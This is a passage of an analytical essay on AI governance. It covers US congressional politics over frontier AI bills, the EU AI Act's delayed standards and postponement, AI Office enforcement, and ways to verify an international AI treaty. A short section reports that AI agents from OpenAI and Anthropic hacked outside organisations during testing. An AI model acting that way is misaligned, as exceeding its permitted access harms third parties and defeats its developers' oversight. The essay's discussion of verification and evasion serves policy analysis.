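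These sums show that the industry had access and could make support for regulation risky. They do not show that it bought a particular decision, because lobbying reports omit how much a company spent on each bill and what its lobbyists asked for. Some of the money went to the other side, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to a group that supports AI safeguards.

Competition between committees probably also slowed the effort, though the evidence is indirect. The speaker sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Trahan sits, and the Science Committee, where Beyer sits. Members also disagreed about which department should be in charge. Trahan chose the Commerce Department, where the public could see the work, over "the national security apparatus". A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models,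 and one from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let Homeland Security order shutdowns.

The Senate had a similar problem. Its Republican leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, but the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, was not part of those talks. She opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak and later published her own framework, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes as covering "catastrophic" risks.

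As with Social Security, disagreement over the remedy therefore explains much of the inaction. Yet sponsors from both parties had already compromised on one bill, and House leaders did not give it a vote. In September, White House opposition was probably the decisive obstacle, because Johnson largely deferred to Trump and few Republicans had a reason to defy them both before an election. Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they expected to control at least one chamber in January and could then write a bill they liked better.

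### After the November elections

The Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate and will take control in January 2027. They will choose which bills reach a vote, so a Republican speaker will no longer be able to keep an AI bill off the House floor. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Some members are preparing for this. Beyer, Moran and the Democrat George Whitesides are starting a House caucus on AI safety. Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which helped bring about the locks on nuclear weapons. A joint committee could ease the rivalry between existing committees, although their chairs would have to give up some authority.

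Trump will still be able to veto whatever they pass. His tone has softened since September. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The sponsors could instead attach a testing requirement to a bill Trump wants, as supporters of chip controls did with the defence bill. They could also offer him the national rule he has sought since 2025, accepting some preemption of state laws in return for compulsory audits. Many of the safety groups that want audits have said they would oppose that bargain if it replaced strong state laws with a weaker federal standard.

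## The European Union's AI Act after its adoption

Unlike Congress, the European Union has passed a general AI law. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages over the next three years. In July 2026, legislators postponed the largest group of duties by 16 months, days before it was due to apply. At the time, the technical standards were unfinished, some national authorities did not yet exist, and companies and the American government wanted lighter rules.

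### Duties for uses and duties for models

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems based on the risks of their use and general-purpose models based on their capabilities. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added the chapter on these models.

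A high-risk system is one that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage their risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, inform users and make human oversight possible. The systems must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose.

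Developers of general-purpose models must meet transparency rules, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose.

### How a standard gets legal force

The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, for example, but leaves the methods of measuring robustness to technical standards. The Commission requests these from CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 European countries. The process has four steps:

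1. The Commission sends a request listing the subjects it wants standards to cover. For the AI Act there are ten, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its members come from large and small companies, universities, consumer groups and other organisations.
3. National members and the public comment on each draft, and the members normally then hold a formal vote.
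4. The Commission checks that the published standard matches the law and, if it does, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once a standard is on that list, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they must then show that their method is good enough. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and writes about AI standards, describes this option as more complex and costly.

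### Eighteen months late

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). That decision replaced the first request with one that matched the final law and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later.

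Euronews (2025) had already reported in April that the standards would not be ready until 2026, so the new deadline was unrealistic from the start. That September, the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, gave the deadline as August 2026 instead. It projected that the first standards would arrive in the second half of 2026, about when companies would have to comply with the law.

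CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the exceptional measures that the standards bodies took in October 2025 to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the comments on a draft were favourable, the members would skip the formal vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version.

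CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It gained legal force on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 18 months after the first deadline and ten weeks after the main high-risk duties were originally due to start.

The standards bodies told the Council that the work was technically complex and the first of its kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. Smith adds that the bodies had limited resources and that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established state of the art. In a separate post, he describes heated disputes among the hundreds of experts over working methods and rules of participation.

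More staff and better procedures could have solved some of these problems, but establishing a state of the art required research. The order in which the standards were completed fits this distinction. EN 18286 covers quality management (how a company controls and documents its work), for which other industries have had standards for decades. A robustness standard has to specify how to test whether a system will keep working in unfamiliar conditions, which is much closer to the unsolved problems of testing AI models. But the novelty of AI cannot explain all of the delay, since Smith notes that the revision of a European cement standard has taken more than ten years.

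Faster drafting also raises a concern about transparency. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in developing the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Companies help write standards that will later serve as evidence that they have obeyed the law, so outsiders have good reason to want to see how the experts reach their decisions.

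### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a larger package to simplify EU digital law. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the proposal did not simply move the high-risk deadline. For the uses in Annex III, the duties would have started on whichever of these dates came first:

- six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate guidance were available;
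- 2 December 2027.

If the Commission had confirmed at the end of 2026 that everything was ready, companies using AI for hiring would have had to comply from the end of June 2027. For products in Annex I, the rules would have applied 12 months after the confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

This formula would have given companies a reason to delay the standards. Some companies sit on the committee that writes them, and each month of delay would have postponed their own duties by a month, up to the final date.

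The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dropped the formula and applied the two latest dates to everyone. Companies no longer gain anything by delaying the standards, unless they expect another postponement. But the duties also cannot start early if the standards are ready sooner.

Negotiators expected an agreement in late April 2026, but disagreements over the products in Annex I delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records that the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

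| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on harmful practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
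| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The sixteen-month postponement will leave many more systems exempt from the high-risk duties, possibly for years, because the duties do not apply to systems put on the market before they take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. A company that sells one unit of a hiring system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the duties. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

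### What caused the postponement

To justify the delay, legislators wrote in the regulation that standards and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. They wrote that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs, and that consultations with stakeholders had shown a need for simpler rules.

There is strong evidence that the technical work was unfinished. No harmonised standard had legal force on 2 August 2026. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission also missed a second deadline, 2 February 2026, for its guidance on which systems count as high-risk, because officials wanted more time to work through comments. Without this guidance, a company could be unsure whether the duties applied to it.

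Each country also needs an authority to check high-risk systems on its market, and approved bodies to assess the systems that need outside certification. Several countries had not named their enforcement bodies by early 2026. The authorities' powers began that August, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that in practice a country can start enforcement only once it has set up its authority.

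Governments can appoint an authority without technical standards, so the late standards do not excuse this delay. The cause could be a shortage of qualified staff, a low priority for AI, or both. National governments also had a conflict of interest, because they voted in the Council on whether to postpone rules that several of them were not ready to enforce.

There is good evidence of political pressure, but less evidence that it determined the outcome. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser write that commentators saw the Trump administration's influence behind the Commission's decision to revise the Act. The administration had reportedly pressed the EU to loosen its rules, especially for very large American AI companies. But the rules on general-purpose models, which most directly affect those companies as developers, kept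 their dates. If American pressure had decided the matter, one would expect those rules to have been delayed.

Concern about the costs to European companies is easier to see in the resulting deal. Marilena Raouna, deputy minister for European affairs of Cyprus, which held the Council's presidency, welcomed it for "reducing recurring administrative costs", as quoted in CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*. The Omnibus also made changes that late standards cannot explain. It moved AI in machinery to that industry's own safety law, gave mid-sized companies some of the relief that small ones already had, and weakened a duty to train staff in using AI.

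The late standards were probably the main reason for a postponement in 2026, since the first version of the Commission's proposal tied the new date to them. The wish to cut companies' costs better explains why legislators chose the latest dates in the proposal and added other concessions. It is harder to say whether legislators would have postponed the duties if the standards had been ready.

### Was the postponement justified?

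Supporters of the delay argue that companies cannot follow rules whose technical content nobody has written. Companies could have complied without standards, but they would have had to guess what each national authority would accept, and the authorities might have disagreed. Smith gives the example of cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessment, instead of checking their own products, until a harmonised standard was available in 2025.

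Companies also need time to adapt after a standard appears. EN 18286 took about three months to gain legal force after adoption, and in its proposal the Commission considered another six months enough for Annex III systems. On the same timeline, the remaining standards must be finished by about the start of March 2027 for the December deadline to be workable. The Commission's request to the standards bodies expires on 28 February 2027. If those bodies meet their target of the end of 2026, they will have only about two months to spare.

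Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser defend revision more generally, arguing that nobody yet understands the long-term effects of AI, so legislators should expect to change the rules as they learn. This is a good reason to correct rules that have worked badly, but the Act's high-risk duties had not yet applied to anyone. Legislators had learned that preparation was behind schedule, but they had not learned whether the duties protected people.

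The case against the delay is that it rewarded companies that prepared slowly. Companies had known the final text since 2024. Those that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, while competitors that waited lost nothing. The delay also makes the next deadline less believable. Suppose preparing early costs a company €2 million more than waiting, and being unready would cost it €5 million. Preparing early is worthwhile only if the company thinks the deadline has more than a 40 percent chance of holding. DuPont reasoned the same way about CFC substitutes.

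Legislators could have reduced this problem by attaching conditions to the delay. When the US Congress extended the deadline for automatic train braking, it reserved the last two years for railways that had already installed their equipment. The EU instead gave every company the same extension. It could also have started some duties earlier, since companies can keep logs and documents without an agreed test of robustness. A split timetable would have been more complicated, and companies might have had to revise their early work once the standards were ready, but it would have given some protection sooner.

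Some postponement was therefore reasonable, but the standards' lateness did not justify delaying every high-risk duty by the same amount.

### The rules that kept their date

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fully enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during that year.

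The duties on developers of general-purpose AI models did not have to wait for standards from CEN and CENELEC. Developers can rely on a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate, although following it does not give them a presumption of conformity. They also answer only to the Commission, so no national government could delay enforcement by failing to appoint an authority. The comparison with high-risk systems is imperfect because far fewer companies develop general-purpose models. Still, it suggests that a law can start on time without finished standards if it provides a workable substitute and a single enforcer.

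Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from these developers and, where necessary, access to their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August. These rules cover how a developer must give access, how the Commission chooses independent experts to evaluate a model, and how a developer can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

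Unlike the British and American testing institutes, the AI Office can insist on access to models. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, or €1.2 billion for a company that sells €40 billion a year, which is far more than California's SB 53 allows. The Office can investigate and punish developers, but they do not need its approval to release a model.

The Omnibus also expanded the Office's authority over AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on models. The Office now supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

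Before the new powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that over 40 worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The office can also consult the 60 outside experts on the scientific panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about losses of control over models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

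Forty specialists are probably enough to question a small number of frontier developers, but not to test all their models in depth while also supervising thousands of products. Legislators seem to have seen this problem, because the preamble to the Omnibus says the Commission should give the Office adequate money and enough permanent experts. However, the preamble provides no funds.

### Does the law cover accidents during testing?

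The Commission first used its new powers to request information from some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in September 2026. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients.

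In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. The cases were the Hugging Face break-in and the incidents during Claude's cyber tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

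Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

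The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission's apparent position makes sense as policy. These agents affected real organisations outside the laboratory, and a duty to assess a model's risks is much less useful if it does not cover the period when developers are testing dangerous abilities with safeguards off. But a company should be able to tell from the text of a law whether it can be fined. Fines for testing accidents might also lead developers to run fewer realistic tests, or to disclose less when something goes wrong.

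If the lawyers are right, the wording of the law would prevent the AI Office from punishing such incidents, even with more staff or better tests. Legislators would have to narrow the exemption, only months after they finished amending the Act. If the Commission instead fines either company, it could ask the EU's courts to decide how far the exemption extends.

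## Verifying an international agreement on AI

The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the AI Act, but no authority could fine China or the United States for secretly training a model it had promised not to train. A treaty between them would have to rely on each side checking what the other was doing. Some researchers think governments could eventually verify compliance because training a frontier model takes chips, electricity and people that inspectors can count. Steven Koonin, a physicist and former official at the US Energy Department, thinks AI development leaves too little to inspect.

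### Koonin's three problems

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders. His objections concern attempts to restrain the development of more capable models worldwide.

A country that builds nuclear weapons needs enrichment plants or reactors, and inspectors can visit them and count the material. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, but companies that make DNA can at least screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin argues that AI offers no similar means of verification, because a national AI programme lacks "any unique observable footprint". The chips are sold openly, researchers publish their methods, and a finished model is a file that anyone can copy in seconds.

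He also doubts that states would comply. Governments signed climate agreements at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, then missed or revised their targets when the costs became visible. AI offers military as well as economic advantages, so states would be more tempted to cheat. Democracies would have to comply in the open, while authoritarian states could do as they pleased.

The third problem Koonin raises is that AI is useful to almost everyone. Most countries gave up little of daily value when they chose not to build nuclear weapons. Limits on AI might deny them better cancer diagnosis, higher crop yields and faster drug development. Koonin thinks no government could resist the pressure for long.

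The climate example shows that verification and self-interest are separate problems. Countries could measure each other's emissions reasonably well, but missing a target cost them little. A state has reason to comply when

d × P > G

where d is the chance of detection, P is what the state loses if others catch it, and G is what it gains by cheating. Verification raises only d. With invented figures, if cheating is worth $100 billion and the penalty is $150 billion, the chance of detection has to exceed two-thirds. If there is no penalty, perfect inspection achieves nothing. The ozone treaty worked partly because its trade restrictions made staying out expensive. Koonin expects G to grow as AI becomes more decisive in war, so a treaty that held at first could fail later.

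The third problem is serious for a treaty that halts all frontier development, but much less so for one that requires developers to test their largest models before release, because testing would delay some benefits but not prevent them.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules on work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Organisations would declare their chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

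1. The declared work really happened as described.
2. That work followed the rules, for example because the model passed a required test.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large number of undeclared chips.

A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever violation was hardest to detect. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching each of three other kinds of violation but a 10 percent chance of finding hidden chips, the government would hide chips.

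Inspectors could use compute accounting for the first and third tasks. The developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training. Inspectors rerun a few short stretches of the training in a secure facility that both sides trust, and check whether they get the same results. They then add up the computing that all the declared work required and compare it with what the data centre's chips could have done. The gap has to be too small to conceal a violation. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5 percent margin of error could hide the work of 5,000.

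The developer's model and code are extremely valuable, so the secure facility would take in a great deal of information but release very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail".

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of methods. Each could in principle do all four jobs, so one layer could catch what another missed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
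| Security features in chips | The chip runs only approved system software and keeps a signed record of its work | Rivals must trust the chip's design and manufacture |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips | The strongest version needs redesigned equipment beside the chips |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, which inspectors compare with the declared work | Imprecise, and the analysis is unsolved |
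| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can see some of their employer's declarations and privately report false ones | Depends on how many staff know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff on agreed subjects | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries may not trust the findings |

The first three layers are unfinished, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Chips pose the hardest security problem. China and the United States would each have to believe that the other's chips contained no hidden weakness, and neither could easily add better security to chips already in use. Taps and sensors avoid some of this difficulty because engineers can attach them to existing machines. But precise measurements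 might require a device for every chip, and Nvidia alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

The last three layers need little new technology. They rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret among many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is

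1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%

For a group of 20, it is only 18 percent. A government would presumably choose a small, loyal group and watch its members closely. As AI does more of the work of building AI, such a group could also accomplish more, so progress in AI weakens the methods closest to ready.

Little money has gone into the unfinished layers. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one leading approach, which would put a secure processor beside each AI chip. That is less than Nvidia reportedly spent fighting one senator's chip legislation. The slow progress so far is therefore weak evidence of how hard the problems are.

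### How long the missing pieces would take

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimate how soon governments could use verification measures. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means the measure needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. Building and installing the equipment would take longer.

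| Measure | Feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, their owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection and monitoring of chip factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | High | Under 2 years |
| Recognising a chip's work from its power use and network traffic | High | Under 2 years |
| Rerunning parts of declared training | Medium | 1–5 years |
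| Secure processor beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures and call their own assumptions "very optimistic". They assume, for example, that the major powers want an agreement as strongly as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even with that political will, they estimate that several measures would take years, so the ratings cannot show that political will is the only thing missing.

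The report also shows how far political will can make up for missing technology. If governments let inspectors enter every data centre, count the chips and read the code, they need much less new hardware. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see secret code could live on site, with limited contact with home, until the secrets are out of date. Few governments would accept that today. Better technology would let inspectors check compliance while learning less about everything else, which would make an agreement easier to accept.

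### Could a country hide a training run?

Koonin's claim about footprints combines two questions, whether others can find a data centre and whether they can tell what it is being used for. The evidence is against him on the first question when the data centre is large. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and they cite an estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that leading developers were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. At Scher and Thiergart's rate, 300,000 H100s would need about 390 megawatts, along with cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can photograph.

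Koonin is largely right about the second question. Satellites probably cannot distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. A government could also disguise training as the everyday running of a finished model, which often uses chips less intensively. If it halved the intensity of training to match, training would take twice as long, but a government might accept the delay.

His example is a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which a developer trains on rented computers. A common approximation for the number of operations is

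6 × parameters × pieces of training text

With 15 trillion pieces of text, that comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. A treaty with that threshold would not cover the model. Small training runs like this one are hard to police, and Baker and colleagues accept this by leaving them out.

Hidden groups of chips are a greater threat to a treaty. A government could spread 100,000 chips over 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a state could afford this even if it made training 30 percent more expensive. They conclude that inspectors should track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding the buildings that house them.

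Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so AI does have the kind of physical chokepoint that Koonin says it lacks. This chokepoint works best for future chips, because millions were already in use before anyone kept a central register. Smugglers have also allegedly used dummy servers to fool inspectors. Location checks of the kind Congress has considered would help track registered chips, but could not find a chip whose owner kept it offline.

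Algorithmic progress makes the problem harder every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. If a model takes N₀ chips today, then t years later an equally capable one takes about

N₀ / 3ᵗ

A task that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five. Some of the technical measures for verifying an agreement might take five years to build. By then, a country could secretly repeat today's largest training runs with a few hundred chips.

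Baker and colleagues agree that verification cannot keep a particular capability out of reach forever. It could be used to monitor the most capable models, which would still need the most computing, and give defenders time to prepare before others caught up. Koonin also wants governments to invest in defences. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether a few years of delay would justify the cost and intrusion of inspections.

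Koonin prefers narrow agreements, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. The case for restraint is clearer there, but counting chips would help less because a small specialised model might be enough to cause harm. He offers DNA screening as a template, which works because companies can examine an order for DNA no matter what the customer used to design it. An agreement on AI attacks against nuclear command systems would have no such product to examine.

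### The nuclear test ban talks

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union faced a similar verification problem between 1958 and 1963, when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive debris that other countries could collect, but an underground test might produce only a tremor that could be mistaken for an earthquake. An explosion first pushes the ground outward in all directions, while an earthquake pushes it outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others. Seismologists could compare this first movement at several stations to tell the two apart, but background noise hid it when the signal was weak.

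In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva and agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships to detect nuclear tests. They thought it could distinguish most earthquakes from underground explosions of five kilotons or more, and inspectors would visit the sites of unexplained tremors. But they had data from only one suitable underground test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada.

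That October the United States carried out more underground tests, and the signals were weaker than the experts had expected. In January 1959 American negotiators said that the network would work reliably only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. American scientists then calculated that setting off an explosion inside a huge cavity might make its signal up to 300 times smaller. Soviet negotiators now faced demands for a stricter system than the one they had agreed to.

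The talks increasingly focused on how many inspections each side would allow a year. The Western powers asked for about 20 in the Soviet Union, which offered three in 1960 and later withdrew the offer. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, believing an American negotiator had suggested that number. President Kennedy replied that the negotiator had said eight to ten. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the bargaining stopped there.

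Suppose that the network recorded 100 unexplained tremors a year, that inspectors picked sites at random, and that a visit always revealed a test.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

In practice, inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, so their chances of finding a test would have been better. The number of inspections mattered, especially against a series of tests, but seismologists could not show that seven were enough and three were not, because that depended on how much risk each government would accept.

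In July 1963 the negotiators dropped underground tests from the talks and within ten days agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect without entering the others' territory. The treaty required no inspections. Both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

In 1959 the technical dispute did contribute to the delay, because new measurements had changed what a treaty would need. By 1963 it mainly reflected political resistance. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as potential spies. He told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections and had looked foolish when the Americans wanted more. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a complete ban. They supported even a partial ban only on conditions that included a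 strong programme of underground tests. Seismology later improved a great deal, but countries did not sign a complete ban until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

The nuclear test-ban talks support Baker and colleagues' advice to have skilled attackers test verification systems before governments depend on them. The experts in 1958 promised more than their data could support, and the correction damaged trust. The partial ban suggests that governments could begin with what they can already observe, such as the largest data centres. Developers might then move their work to whatever the treaty left out, as the superpowers moved their tests underground.

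### Why governments resist an agreement

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the policy institute Chatham House, attribute the lack of an enforceable agreement mainly to politics. In their account, the United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot let outsiders examine its models and training. International bodies lack enforcement powers, and their members disagree about how much AI matters. Private companies hold most of the expertise and information. Governments also increasingly disagree about basic facts, including which institutions' risk assessments to trust.

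Better verification would help with only some of these barriers. A secure facility that revealed only a test result could answer part of China's objection, if China trusted the hardware. It could also give both governments some facts that neither had to take on trust. But better verification would do little to persuade an American administration that opposes strict regulation in general.

The United States does have a reason to want a treaty, because domestic law cannot limit what Chinese developers build. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, gave competition with China as his reason for rejecting a moratorium, and a limit that bound both countries would answer that concern. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis may be necessary before governments see it this way.

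### Limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry, with perplexity as a shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and there are n pieces, then

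perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one in eight would score 8. Lower scores are better, so a limit would bar models from scoring below a set number.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with proven safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Their reason was that even a well-behaved AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

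Perplexity has an advantage for verification because it is a single number. An inspector could run a model in a secure facility, on text the developer had never seen, and take away only the score. This is far easier than establishing that a model is safe. But the inspector would learn nothing about undeclared models.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to this one:

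- **It misses much of what makes models capable.** Developers calculate it after the first stage of training. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches a model by trial and reward to write code or solve scientific problems, so two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do.
- **It is easy to game.** A developer near the limit could, for instance, make a model worse at predicting unimportant text without making it less capable at anything else.
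- **It would push developers towards more reinforcement learning**, which the limit would not restrict.

The last objection resembles a problem with the partial test ban, which moved nuclear testing underground. Such training may also make models harder to monitor, which is a safety concern. A limit would need to count computing from both stages, or combine perplexity with tests of the finished model. Pachocki's proposal allowed for other measurements.

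The proposal is also voluntary. As Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt the common limits and promise not to cross any of them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A lab that doubted its rivals' promises would have reason to break its own.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei set the condition that a pause be verifiable and global. Meeting that condition would remove this doubt, but nobody can verify a worldwide pause today, so a company could accept the condition without expecting ever to stop. Whether the company is sincere depends on what it does to make verification possible.

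The condition may also be stricter than necessary. Scher and Thiergart point out that if export controls and strong security preserved its lead, the United States could control frontier development for a time through domestic law.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with access like an employee's. It also proposes a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations check such figures from inside the company.

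Verification can be hard even when a company cooperates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it. The Chinese and American governments would be unlikely to trust an inspector that much, and each would have more to hide than Anthropic did.

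Secure computing could reduce the need for such trust by letting inspectors run agreed tests on information they never see. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into current systems.

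## What the cases share, where they differ, and how rules can be designed

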